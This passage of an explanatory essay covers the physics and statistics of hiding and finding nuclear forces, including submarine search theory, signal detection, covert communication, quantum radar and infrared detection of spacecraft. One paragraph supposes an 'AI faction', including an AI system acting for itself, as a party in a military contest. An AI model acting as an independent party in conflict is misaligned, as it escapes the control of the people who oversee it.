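# Hiding and finding at the physical limits of sensing

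## What it takes to find a hidden force, and why retaliation depends on hiding

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if enough of those weapons would survive the attack. To help them survive, a country can shield them with concrete, build a great many, keep them moving, or hide them. Strategists have trusted hiding most since 1960, when the United States first sent submarines with Polaris nuclear missiles to sea. A missile submarine is nuclear-powered, carries long-range nuclear missiles, and can stay submerged for a whole patrol. Its safety depends on the enemy not knowing where it is.

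That safety depends on how well concealment works against sensing, and both keep improving. If two rivals both had the best sensors and concealment that physics allows, either the hider or the seeker might have the advantage. Which one does may differ between the deep ocean, where missile submarines hide today, and space, where retaliatory weapons might hide in future.

### Striking first and striking back

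A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war. A disarming first strike aims to destroy the opponent's means of retaliation before the opponent can use them. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive.

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that to deter, a country needs the ability to strike second, and that a peacetime count of its weapons is a poor measure of that ability. Many people in the 1950s thought that owning the bomb was enough. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, wrote that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would hold off an enemy with ten thousand nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter worked through Rovere's example, giving each bomber its own base and a shelter that could survive anywhere outside the bomb's crater. He still put the chance of a bomber surviving the attack on it at about one in a million.

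The economist Thomas Schelling used this to explain when a rivalry is stable. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguished a balance in which either side can destroy the other from one in which both can do so no matter who strikes first. He gave the example of the Old West revolver, which let either gunfighter kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. Each man therefore had a reason to draw first, and a further reason because he knew the other was thinking the same. If both had been sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have gained by drawing early. Similarly, when neither of two states can destroy the other's power to retaliate, both have little temptation to attack and less need to react in haste to a warning that may be false. Bernard Brodie, another early nuclear strategist, defined stability in much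 the same way. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* repeats his definition, which is that each nation believes the disadvantages of striking first far outweigh the advantage.

A country can try to reach this condition just by building more missiles. In Schelling's example, it needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles at a force of 200, more than 800 at a force of 400 (two per target), and more than 2,400 at a force of 800 (three per target). So a large force is safer than a small one even if the enemy's force grows in proportion. But this depends on the even odds. If better aim raised the chance of a kill to nine in ten, fewer than 800 shots would on average reduce a force of 800 to below 100. Aim did improve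 during the Cold War, and satellites found the fixed sites. Mendenhall (2018), in *Fluid Foundations*, traces the American turn towards submarines to this growing vulnerability of land-based weapons.

An accurate missile is no use against a submarine at sea unless the attacker knows where the submarine is. Schelling therefore thought that an undetectable missile submarine should reassure both sides, because its owner could still fire after being attacked and so would not need to fire first. He even doubted whether the United States should want to be the only country with one. An American government with no intention of attacking would be better off if the Soviet Union felt sure of surviving an attack, and so had no reason to panic.

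A retaliatory force needs more than concealment. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for any such force: it must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. Concealment mainly helps with survival, which matters most here because a force that doesn't survive never reaches the later hurdles.

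### The seeker's tasks

A signature is any physical trace a thing leaves that a sensor could pick up, such as heat, sound, a magnetic disturbance or a wake. The seeker starts from a signature and has five things to do, in this order:

1. Detect: notice a signal that stands out from the background.
2. Locate: work out where the source is, closely enough to act on.
3. Identify: establish that the source is the weapon in question and not a trawler, a whale or a decoy.
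4. Track: keep the estimate of its position up to date as it moves.
5. Hit: bring a weapon to bear before the target moves out of reach or fires.

Military writers divide the sequence into slightly different steps. American targeting doctrine, in *JP 3-60* (2018), uses find, fix, track, target and engage. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, splits the hunt for missile submarines into search and detection, localization, identification and tracking. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that within the first quarter of the new century it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the surface of the Earth. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes his remark as an unofficial slogan of the service. The forecast covered only the surface. Stefanick likewise assumes that satellites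 can see submarines in port or on the surface, and that finding them becomes hard when they dive.

Detecting a submarine does not by itself identify or locate it, as a Cold War patrol shows. On March 17, 1978, USS *Batfish*, an American attack submarine (a nuclear-powered submarine built to hunt ships and other submarines), picked up a sound in the Norwegian Sea. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep*, the sonar supervisor reported only a compass bearing and the words "possible Soviet submarine". This detection included no distance and only a provisional identity. *Batfish* was using passive sonar, which listens for sound the target makes, and Stefanick explains that it gives a direction and at best a rough idea of range. The listener has to manoeuvre and compare bearings to get a position.

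*Batfish* also began its search with a warning from Norwegian intelligence, spy satellites and seabed hydrophones that a Soviet missile submarine was on its way. The crew found the submarine, confirmed what it was and followed it for 51 hours before losing it in a severe storm. A patrol aircraft flew out from Iceland to look for it, and there was intermittent contact the next day, but the Americans could not track it reliably again until late on March 21, two days after the loss. During those two days they knew what they were looking for and roughly where it had been, but for much of that time they could not have aimed a weapon at it.

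After that, *Batfish* trailed the Soviet boat for 44 days without a break. The Soviet boat made this easier. It was the noisier of the two, manoeuvred on a rigid schedule, and often used active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo, revealing its user to anyone nearby. The American captain, Thomas Evans, had no doubt that Soviet crews would change their habits in a war. *Batfish* also never had to attempt the fifth task.

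After a seeker loses contact with a submarine, the area it must search grows with the square of the time. A submarine moving at *v* knots can be anywhere within a circle of radius *vt* nautical miles after *t* hours, which has an area of π(*vt*)². At a quiet five knots, that area is about 20 square nautical miles after half an hour and about 7,900 after ten hours. After two days, the length of the *Batfish* gap, it is about 180,000 square nautical miles, more than the area of Spain. Stefanick calls this region the area of uncertainty. Any knowledge of the target's habits makes it smaller, but it keeps growing until the seeker regains contact.

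The chances of success at each task also multiply. If each of the five succeeded nine times in ten, given success at the one before, the whole sequence would succeed only about 59 times in a hundred. The hider needs to make only one task fail. Any announcement that a new sensor "can detect submarines" is therefore reason for caution, because detection is only the first of the five tasks, and such announcements usually leave out the range, the rate of false alarms and what happens after detection.

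### Three kinds of limit

When someone says that a submarine cannot be found, the word "cannot" may mean three quite different things.

A physical limit may be a law of nature, which no design or budget can get around. The opacity of the sea is largely a limit of this kind. Mendenhall calls it a geophysical fact that only sound travels through seawater well enough for long-range sensing. Radar covers the sky well but barely penetrates the sea's surface. In space, by contrast, a law of nature makes hiding harder, because a working machine must give off waste heat.

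It may refer to a limit of engineering, where physics permits the device but nobody yet knows how to build it. One example is a small underwater drone that could silently follow a nuclear submarine for weeks. Stefanick doubts that drones will manage this reliably within the next decade or two, mainly because they lack the endurance. Mendenhall gives more weight to the number of drones. She argues that when one drone in a large network detects a submarine, the others can converge on it, which closes the old gap between detecting a submarine and locating it. The two disagree about what engineers will achieve and how soon the hider will be able to counter it, but neither cites a law of nature that would rule such drones out.

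The limit may instead be cost. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean open to them, and Stefanick judges that hunting them there would take enormous military spending for a very uncertain result. If one sensor could detect every submarine within ten kilometres, which is a generous assumption, it would cover about 314 square kilometres. Covering 30 million square kilometres would then take about 95,000 sensors, before any allowance for overlap, breakdowns or sabotage. That is far beyond any present navy, though physically possible.

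Both sides have to spend money, though, and their relative costs are what matter. Wohlstetter made this point about scattering bombers over more airfields, where each new base cost the defender far more than the attacker would spend on the one extra weapon needed to destroy it. Hiding is worth the money as long as the seeker has to spend more to cancel a measure of concealment than the hider spent on it. The ratio of those costs may stay the same even if both sides become a thousand times richer.

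In practice, the three kinds of limit combine. The range at which a submarine can be detected depends on how fast sound fades in seawater (nature), how much sound the submarine makes (engineering), and how closely the seeker can afford to space its microphones (money). Even a mathematical limit may apply only to the equipment at hand. Stefanick reports that a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become too dense, but a better sensor would produce fewer false alarms.

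Greater intelligence affects the three limits differently. It can remove an engineering limit, which is ignorance of how to build something. It can reduce a cost limit through cheaper manufacture and better use of what already exists. It cannot change a law of nature, though it may discover that a supposed law was only an engineering problem. Technological maturity is the state in which almost no engineering limits remain, so nearly anything that physics allows and that doesn't cost too much can be built. The essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* imagines a war between two equally strong AI civilizations that have reached this state and obey known physics, and concludes that the defender has a strong advantage.

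The parties to such a contest need not be states. An AI faction is an AI system, or a group of people and AI systems, that acts as one party in a conflict. A government whose AI designs its sensors would count, and so would an AI system that acted for itself. Researchers have begun to treat the contest as a practical matter. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND Corporation study to which Zachary Burdette contributed, includes hiding versus finding as one of its four competitions. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) report the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on advanced AI, that superintelligent systems will locate an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They reply that physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise,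 gets through churning seawater. Aschenbrenner's argument is about engineering and cost, and the reply is about physical limits, so they could both be right up to a point. Which one prevails depends on how much signal is left for a perfect sensor to find.

Schelling left the same question open in 1960. He wrote that science might let each side make its retaliatory forces safe whatever the other did, or that nature might have "planted mischievous secrets ahead of us", so that ways to destroy such forces would keep outpacing ways to protect them. Most forecasts since then have looked only a few decades ahead. A finding that submarines are safe for that long may rest entirely on engineering and cost, and if so, it does not apply at technological maturity. Even near-term forecasts disagree. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, expects the hider to keep the advantage because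 he finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only incrementally. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warn that keeping a missile submarine hidden from the coming sensors may be impossible.

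## How noise, false alarms and area limit a search

Some limits on sensing come from statistics and geometry, so they apply everywhere, including the ocean and space. They govern how well a sensor can tell a faint signal from noise, how long it takes to search a large area, and whether a series of contacts forms a track.

### Telling a signal from noise

A sensor's output fluctuates even when no target is near, because of noise from both the surroundings and the sensor itself. The receiver is the part of the system that decides whether a reading contains noise alone or noise plus a signal. It can miss a target or raise a false alarm. *Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling* (Forrest, 1987) gives a standard way to balance these two errors, the Neyman-Pearson criterion. The seeker sets the highest tolerable false-alarm rate, then picks the rule that detects the most targets without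 exceeding it.

In the simplest case the rule is a threshold, and the receiver reports a target whenever the reading exceeds it. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses. To reduce both errors at once, the seeker needs more signal, less noise or a longer look. For noise that follows a bell curve, Forrest combines these into one number, the detection index *d*, which fixes the whole trade:

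false-alarm probability = 1 − Φ(*v*)

detection probability = 1 − Φ(*v* − √*d*)

Here *v* is the threshold, measured in units of the typical fluctuation, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*. A navy that wants to detect 90% of targets with one false alarm per 1,000 readings needs a threshold of 3.09 and an index of about 19. Raising the threshold to 4.75 cuts false alarms to one per million readings, but at the same index detection drops to about 35%. Getting back to 90% takes an index of about 36, a little less than double the original, so bell-curve noise is fairly easy to suppress. Whales, wrecks and decoys are harder to deal with because they give off or reflect real signals that a longer look does not average away.

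The index also depends on what the seeker knows about the signal. If the seeker knows the exact waveform, *d* = 2*tB*(*S*/*N*), where *t* is the observation time, *B* is the range of frequencies the receiver takes in, and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If the signal is a random hiss much weaker than the noise, *d* = *tB*(*S*/*N*)². A signal ten times fainter takes ten times as long to detect if the waveform is known, and a hundred times as long if it is a hiss. A hider who removes steady, recognisable tones therefore weakens the signal and also leaves the seeker without a known waveform to look for.

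Even a good detector gives mostly false reports when targets are rare. For example, suppose a sensor detects a submarine 90% of the time and gives one false alarm per 1,000 empty cells. If it scans an ocean of 100,000 cells containing 10 submarines once, it will give about 9 true reports and 100 false ones, so each report has about a one in twelve chance of being correct.

Forrest gives a formula for how strong the evidence should be before the receiver reports a target. If correct decisions cost nothing, the reading should be at least *K* times as likely with a target present as without one, where

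*K* = (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (1 − *P*)/*P*

and *P* is the chance, before the look, that the cell holds a target. In the example *P* is one in 10,000. If the two errors are equally costly, the evidence must favour a submarine by about 10,000 to 1. If a miss is a thousand times worse, 10 to 1 is enough, and the navy has to live with the extra false alarms.

If the navy looks twice and acts only on cells that give a detection both times, the false reports fall from 100 to about 0.1, while the true ones fall only from 9 to about 8. This assumes that the noise in the two looks is independent and that the submarine stays in its cell between them. If the ocean covers 10 million square kilometres, each cell is ten kilometres across. A submarine at five knots (9.3 km/h) crosses a cell that size in about an hour.

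The noise that competes with a signal is the sum of the sensor's own noise and the background, so improving the sensor helps less as its share of the total shrinks. When the two are equal, a perfect sensor would halve the total. When the sensor contributes only a tenth of the total, a perfect one would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by 11%, which adds about 5% to the detection range if the signal weakens with the square of distance. Background noise is already the main limit for good sonars, whose electronics are quieter than the sea, and for the best infrared telescopes at some wavelengths.

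When background noise dominates, the seeker can reduce it by looking at a smaller patch at a time or by averaging over a longer look. Stefanick points out that both methods have limits in the ocean. A narrower view needs a longer array of sensors, which needs a longer vehicle or careful towing. A longer look takes time that a changing situation may not allow. Random changes in how sound travels through the water also blur the signal over time and distance, which the seeker cannot prevent even with the money to build a longer array.

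### Hidden messages and quantum radar

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) calculates how well noise can hide a radio transmission. In its model, Alice sends a message to Bob, as a submarine might to its headquarters, while Willie, a warden, listens for signs that she is transmitting. Alice and Bob share a secret codebook, but Willie knows everything else about their system, including how strong her signal would be.

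They prove a square-root law. If Alice uses the channel *n* times, she can send a number of bits proportional to √*n* while Willie does little better than guessing whether she is transmitting. If the number of bits grows faster than √*n*, then as *n* grows either Willie almost certainly detects her or Bob cannot read the message. A transmission a hundred times as long can therefore carry only ten times as many bits, and the number of bits per use falls towards zero.

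The proof turns on how well Willie can separate two explanations of what he hears. Alice makes her signal resemble noise, so that from Willie's side the background only becomes slightly louder. With his best possible test, Willie's chance of a false alarm plus his chance of a miss equals 1 − *V*, where *V* measures how far apart the two explanations are. If Alice's signal has power *P* and the noise at Willie's receiver has power σ², then for a weak signal

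*V* ≤ (*P*/2σ²) √(*n*/2)

To keep *V* below a chosen level, Alice must reduce her power in proportion to 1/√*n*. Under this bound, she can keep the sum of Willie's two error probabilities at 0.9 or more by transmitting at about 0.03% of the noise power for a million uses, or about 0.003% for a hundred million.

The same arithmetic applies to a machine that leaks energy unintentionally. Its signature does not fade over time, so a watcher who keeps it in view and knows the background exactly will eventually detect it, however faint it is. A noise-like signature a tenth as strong takes a hundred times as long to detect. Real machines are usually easier to detect than Alice because their signatures contain regular patterns that a receiver can look for.

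However, a moving submarine may leave the sensor's range before the watcher has listened long enough, and nobody knows a natural background exactly. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) cites an earlier result in which Alice gets help from a jammer who does not know when she is transmitting. Because the jammer keeps changing the noise, Willie no longer knows what level to expect, and Alice can send at a steady rate. A background that fluctuates unpredictably can therefore protect a hider better than one that is loud but constant.

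Under the law, Alice can hide only if there is some noise at Willie's receiver. Bash and colleagues suggest that she plan for the thermal noise of the best receiver available. Better engineering would reduce that thermal noise, but even a technologically mature receiver would pick up the noise that arrives from outside along with the signal.

Quantum illumination may help a seeker who sends out a pulse and waits for the echo. The transmitter creates pairs of entangled light beams, whose properties correlate more strongly than classical physics allows. It sends one beam towards the target and keeps the other. The receiver measures the kept beam together with whatever comes back, which helps it pick out the echo from the background. Tan and Shapiro (2008), in *Quantum Illumination with Gaussian States*, found that this works even though loss and noise destroy the entanglement on the way.

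The gain is limited. *Advances in Quantum Radar and Quantum LiDAR* (2023) sets the two error formulas side by side:

ordinary light: error ≤ ½ exp(−*M*η*N*ₛ/4*N*_B)

quantum illumination: error ≤ ½ exp(−*M*η*N*ₛ/*N*_B)

*M* is the number of independent pieces of signal, η the small fraction that returns from the target, *N*ₛ the photons in each piece, and *N*_B the background photons. The two bounds differ only by a factor of four in the exponent, or 6 decibels. If the bound for ordinary light is an error of 7%, the quantum bound is about 0.02%. But ordinary light gets the same result with four times the energy, and the quantum advantage holds only when the transmission is very faint and the background very bright.

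Quantum illumination's fourfold gain would lengthen a radar's range by only about 40%. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out both on the way to the target and on the way back, so range grows as the fourth root of the gain. *Introduction to quantum radar* (2020) recounts that the physicist Seth Lloyd's early analysis implied a gain of about 60 decibels, a factor of a million, which would have multiplied the range by more than thirty. Later theory reduced this to 6 decibels, a factor of four, and *Quantum Illumination and Quantum Radar* (2023) reports proofs that no entangled state can do better.

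Cox, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Illumination Advantage for Classification Among an Arbitrary Library of Targets*, extend the factor-of-four advantage to telling known targets apart, so it would help with identification as well as detection. However, *Noiseless linear amplification in quantum target detection using Gaussian states* (2022) describes receiver designs that achieve the full gain as still elusive. At technological maturity someone would presumably have built one. It would give a radar 40% more range, but the radar still could not detect anything far below the sea surface.

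### Searching a large area

A sensor has to come near its target before any of this applies. The mathematics of search began in the Second World War, when a US Navy research group looked for efficient ways to hunt submarines, as *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) recounts. The mathematician Bernard Koopman wrote up much of the theory and gave it its best-known formula.

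A searcher with detection radius *r* and speed *v* sweeps an area of 2*rv* every hour, so it can cover an area *A* in parallel strips in *A*/(2*rv*) hours. If the target stays still somewhere in that area and the sensor detects everything within its radius, the search is certain to find it.

A moving target may slip into a strip that the searcher has already covered. Forrest models this by cutting the searcher's path into many short legs, placed at random. On a leg of length *l*, the chance that the target lies in the swept strip is 2*rl*/*A*, so the chance of missing it is 1 − 2*rl*/*A*. The chances of missing multiply from one leg to the next, and for many short legs the product comes to exp(−2*rvt*/*A*) after *t* hours. The probability of detection is therefore

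*P* = 1 − exp(−2*rvt*/*A*)

In the time one full sweep takes, the searcher has a 63% chance of finding the target. Reaching 95% takes three times as long and reaching 99% takes 4.6 times as long, but the probability never reaches 100%. For this reason, Stefanick calls the search for missile submarines "an irreducibly random process". These figures overstate the searcher's chances because they assume that checking a false alarm takes no time.

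A real sensor's chance of detecting a target falls off gradually with distance, so search theorists replace 2*r* with a "sweep width", which adds up the chance of detection over every distance at which the target might pass. A sensor that detects half the targets out to 20 kilometres on either side has the same sweep width as one that detects all of them out to 10. A hider can reduce the sweep width by being detectable only now and then. If a target gives off a brief signal every τ hours, and the searcher passes at a relative speed *w* fast enough to get at most one chance to hear it, Forrest's formula gives a sweep width of π*r*²/(*w*τ). For a radius of 10 kilometres, a speed of 18.5 km/h and one signal a day, the sweep width is 0.7 kilometres instead of 20, so the search takes 28 times as long.

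A submarine can try to evade its searcher instead of wandering at random. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs posed this as a game in which a monster hunts a princess in a dark room. As *Problems of search and pursuit of unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023) describes the game, the monster moves at a fixed speed but can turn instantly, and the princess can move at any speed. Shmuel Gal solved the game for a rectangular room. The princess's best strategy is to go to a random spot, stay there for a while, and then move to another random spot. The monster's is to search narrow strips chosen at random. When the detection radius is small, the average time to capture is about *A*/(2*rv*), the same as in Koopman's random search.

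So clever evasion gains the princess little over random movement if she cannot tell where the monster is. A submarine that hears its hunter first is in a much better position because it can move out of the way.

The navy that owns the hidden submarine can also search for the attack submarines hunting it. If both searches are random, Stefanick notes, the chance that one side detects the other first is its detection rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If seabed sensors detect attack submarines at three times the rate at which the attack submarines detect their quarry, the sensors have a three in four chance of detecting first. The navy can raise that chance by laying more sensors.

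The number of machines needed follows from these formulas and the area of the ocean. In an area of 10 million square kilometres, a searcher with a detection radius of 10 kilometres and a speed of 18.5 km/h (ten knots) sweeps about 8,900 square kilometres a day. The seeker needs about 3,400 such searchers to have a 95% chance of finding a given submarine within a day. Watching the whole area continuously takes about 32,000 fixed sensors with the same radius, a third of the earlier figure, which was for an ocean three times as large. The table gives results for different radii, and its last column shows the price per fixed sensor at which the network would cost 100 billion dollars, the assumed cost of a hypothetical submarine fleet.

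| Detection radius | Moving searchers for 95% in a day | Fixed sensors for constant coverage | Price per fixed sensor for a $100 billion network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 340 | 320 | $310 million |
| 10 km | 3,400 | 32,000 | $3.1 million |
| 1 km | 34,000 | 3.2 million | $31,000 |
| 100 m | 340,000 | 320 million | $310 |

If the detection radius shrinks to a tenth, a search needs ten times as many moving searchers or a hundred times as many fixed sensors. If the signal weakens with the square of distance, a submarine has to cut its emissions to a hundredth to shrink the radius that much, so each halving of its emissions doubles the number of fixed sensors needed. The hider has the advantage as long as the quieting costs less than the added sensors. Sound in the ocean does not spread quite like this, so the ratio there will differ.

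This kind of concealment has a limit. An American missile submarine is about 170 metres long, so a sensor that can detect it only within 100 metres has to be almost alongside. A network of sensors with that range would need 320 million of them, and at least twice as many if the submarine can choose between depths. No navy could build, power and connect such a network today, but no law of nature forbids it, and the world's factories already make more than a billion phones a year. If sensors became as cheap as phones, and the seeker could replace them as fast as the hider destroyed them, a mass-produced network would find even a nearly silent submarine.

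Adding sensors also increases the number of false alarms. If each of 32,000 sensors checks for a target once a minute, with one false alarm per million checks, the network produces about 46 false alarms a day. With 320 million sensors, it produces about 460,000. If the noise follows a bell curve, raising the detection index from 36 to 58 brings this back to about 46 a day, and the signal from a nearby target may well be strong enough for that. Raising the index does not give the same reduction in false alarms caused by whales passing the 320 million sensors.

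Geography can greatly reduce the area a seeker has to search. The Miyako Strait, through which Chinese submarines can reach the Philippine Sea, is about 250 kilometres wide according to Stefanick, and 13 sensors with a detection radius of 10 kilometres would span it. A seeker who detects a submarine there knows where its patrol begins and doesn't have to search the ocean for it, but then has to follow it.

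### Following a target through false alarms

The 3,400 searchers in the example cover only about 11% of the ocean at any moment. Over a day they would probably come across a given submarine, but they would soon lose it unless they followed it. If the seeker relies on repeated looks from a distance, a computer program called the tracker has to join separate contacts into a path.

The tracker predicts how far the submarine could have moved since the last contact and searches that region for a new one. Suppose the sensor looks every six hours, each look produces 100 false alarms scattered over the 10 million square kilometres, and the submarine moves at five knots. Six hours after the last contact, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 9,700 square kilometres, which contains 0.1 false alarms on average, so a contact there is probably real. If the sensor misses the submarine on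 that look, the circle is four times as large by the next one and contains 0.4 false alarms on average. After a second miss, the average rises to 0.9.

The more false alarms the circle contains, the more often the tracker joins the wrong contact to the track. Each mistake makes the estimated position less accurate, so the tracker needs a larger circle, which contains more false alarms. Above a certain density of false alarms, the errors grow faster than true contacts can correct them. According to Stefanick, a lower detection probability, more false alarms and a faster target all make this worse, and the tracking program controls none of them.

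A more powerful computer could postpone the choice and keep every possible path under consideration. That helps until chance alone produces paths as convincing as the real one. Arias-Castro, Donoho and Huo (2006) study when this happens in *Adaptive multiscale detection of filamentary structures*. They scatter *n* points at random over a square, except for some placed along an unknown smooth curve, and ask whether any test can detect the curve. If one side of the square represents time and the other represents position along a line, the points are contacts, the curve is the path of a moving target, and a limit on the curve's slope is a limit on the target's speed.

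With about 1,000 random points and such a speed limit, chance often produces a path through √*n*, or about 32, of them. Paths through more than 95 are rare. If a real target produced only 20 contacts, many chance paths would therefore contain at least as many points. Quadrupling the number of false alarms roughly doubles the number of contacts needed to detect a real track. The proof covers every possible test, so a better program can improve the result by at most a constant factor.

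The threshold also depends on how freely the target can turn. For the smoothest paths in the study, it grows as the cube root of *n* instead of the square root. With a million false alarms, ignoring constants, that is about 100 contacts instead of 1,000, so a submarine that often changes course is much harder to pick out. The study's method works well for targets above the threshold. In a simulation with 1,024 points, about one in twenty on a curve, it found a chain of five suspicious strips. Only one of 1,200 simulations of pure noise produced a chain longer than three. Movement in the ocean has another dimension, which changes the exponents, but false alarms can still line up by chance.

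Reducing sensor readings to contacts loses information, because a reading just below the threshold is discarded. Stefanick describes an alternative, track-before-detect, in which the computer adds up the raw readings along possible paths and only then decides whether a target is there. This works better on faint targets, but every sensor must send far more data, over links that an enemy can cut or jam.

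A faint trail is harder to detect when the seeker doesn't know its path. *Searching for a trail of evidence in a maze* (Arias-Castro, Candès and colleagues, 2008) considers a grid of noisy readings whose average is slightly higher along a hidden path of *m* steps. A seeker who knew the path could add up the readings along it and detect a rise of about 1/√*m* times the noise level. If the path is unknown and wanders at random, the threshold is about *m*^(−1/4) times the noise level, and no method works below it. For a path of 10,000 steps, the rise must therefore be about 0.1 times the noise level instead of 0.01, which is ten times larger.

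A hider that chooses the most confusing turns possible does even better. The threshold then shrinks only with the logarithm of *m*, so the seeker gains very little by watching for longer. *Thresholds For Detecting An Anomalous Path From Noisy Environments* (Chatterjee and Zeitouni, 2017) shows that these worst-case limits stay the same if the seeker does not know where the path starts. Arias-Castro and colleagues add that a seeker may be able to detect a path without being able to locate it.

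Tracking several targets is harder because the tracker can confuse them even if every contact is real. In *Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings*, Kunisky and Niles-Weed (2021) move each of *n* identical points a small random distance and study how often the most likely matching of old to new positions is wrong. In a plane, the matching is perfect if the typical movement is much less than 1/*n* of the width of the cloud, or a ten-thousandth for 10,000 points. When the movement is comparable to the distance between neighbours, about 1/√*n* of the width, or a hundredth for 10,000 points, the method mismatches a sizeable share of them. A computer can find the most likely matching quickly, so the errors come from the data, not from limited computing power. *The Planted Matching Problem* (2019) proves that in a simplified version, the change from almost perfect to only partial matching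 happens at an exact threshold.

A seeker can loosen all these limits by collecting better data, most simply by looking more often. If the seeker observes the submarine in the earlier example every hour instead of every six hours, the circle of its possible positions shrinks to 1/36 of the area, and the tracker can tolerate 36 times as many false alarms per look. This requires six times as many looks, and the seeker has to pay for each one, while the hider can try to disrupt it.

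## Why waste heat exposes a working spacecraft

A working spacecraft gives off infrared light because it is warm, and a vacuum, unlike seawater, blocks no signals. Many people therefore think a spacecraft cannot hide. ToughSF, a blog about the physics of science-fiction spacecraft, describes "No Stealth In Space" as the first rule that newcomers to realistic science fiction hear.

### The argument from heat

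A working spacecraft gives off heat. In a vacuum, that heat can leave only as radiation or in matter that the spacecraft expels. The sky behind the spacecraft is at about 3 K (3 degrees Celsius above absolute zero), and infrared telescopes are sensitive enough to pick out something warm against it. So a seeker with good enough telescopes will find the spacecraft.

Because energy is conserved, whatever energy a machine takes in must either build up inside it or leave. Some can leave as a radio beam or as the motion of exhaust, but most ends up as heat, and generating electricity adds much more. SP-100, a reactor that the United States planned to put in orbit, would have given off 2,400 kilowatts of heat to produce 100 kilowatts of electricity (Hafemeister, 1989, *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space*). A submarine's reactor can pass its heat to the sea, but a spacecraft needs radiators,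 which are panels that glow in the infrared. Shields can redirect the heat and heat sinks can delay its release, but neither can destroy it.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface radiates:

*P* = *εσAT*⁴

*A* is the area, *T* the temperature in kelvins and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. The emissivity ε is close to 1 for a good radiator. A square metre radiates 459 watts at 300 K, about room temperature, and about five millionths of a watt at 3 K.

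The heat a radiator emits per square metre is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so a machine would need an impractically large radiator to run as cold as the sky. To shed one megawatt, it needs about 43 square metres of radiator at 800 K or 2,200 square metres at 300 K. At 3 K it would need about 218,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Great Britain, even if the sky sent no heat back.

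Temperature also sets the colour of the glow. A surface at a temperature of *T* kelvin shines most brightly at a wavelength of about 2,900/*T* micrometres, which is about 10 micrometres at 300 K and 3.6 at 800 K. The glow of the 3 K sky peaks at about a millimetre, so the sky's own glow is extremely weak at the wavelengths where a spacecraft is bright.

### A one-megawatt example

Heat that spreads evenly in all directions weakens with the square of distance. At a distance *R*, a telescope receives a flux of

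*F* = *P*/(4π*R*²)

so a telescope that needs a flux *F* can detect the source out to *R* = √(*P*/4π*F*). For a source of one megawatt and a threshold of 10⁻¹⁹ watts per square metre, that is about 890 million kilometres. This is six astronomical units (an astronomical unit, or AU, is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and reaches beyond the orbit of Jupiter.

The weak point is the detection threshold of 10⁻¹⁹ watts per square metre, which at a wavelength of 10 micrometres is only five photons a second on each square metre of mirror. ToughSF once used this threshold for a cooled sensor, but later called the method unreliable because it ignores background noise.

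The infrared sky is much brighter than a 3 K sky would be because dust between the planets absorbs sunlight and glows at about the same wavelengths as a spacecraft. In *How Dark the Sky*, Rigby, Lightsey and colleagues (2022) measured the background light reaching the 6.5-metre James Webb Space Telescope. Below 12.5 micrometres, natural light from the sky limits the sensitivity of almost all its observations. Beyond about 20 micrometres, the main background is heat from the telescope itself, whose mirrors are at 35 to 55 K. Better engineering could cool the mirrors further, but the dust's glow would still reach any telescope in the inner solar system. That glow is faintest at about 3 micrometres. A hotter radiator can be smaller, but it glows at shorter wavelengths, closer to this darkest part of the infrared sky.

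A telescope can subtract the average background light, which leaves only its random fluctuations. ToughSF's requirement that a ship's signal be at least ten times as strong as all the background light in the telescope's field of view is therefore much too strict. Rigby and colleagues give the example of a long Hubble Space Telescope exposure that recorded about 9,000 counts from a faint source and a million from the background. The random fluctuation in a million counts is about 1,000, so the source was nine times as strong as the noise, although the background was over a hundred times brighter than the source.

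A real search suggests the original threshold is about right for a long stare. In *JWST sighting of decameter main-belt asteroids and view on meteorite sources*, Burdanov, de Wit and colleagues (2025) searched 93.5 hours of JWST images of a single star for asteroids crossing the view. Many were too faint to show in one image, so a program added up successive images along many possible paths, as in track-before-detect. The search found 139 previously unknown asteroids, some only about 10 metres across, at distances of 0.9 to 3 AU.

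The faintest object had a brightness of about 0.5 microjansky, a unit of flux per unit of frequency. Through a filter that passes a band about 3 micrometres wide, that is roughly 2 × 10⁻²⁰ watts per square metre. About a seventh of the heat from a 300 K radiator falls within this band, so a ship radiating one megawatt would be equally faint at about 5 AU.

### Staring and scanning

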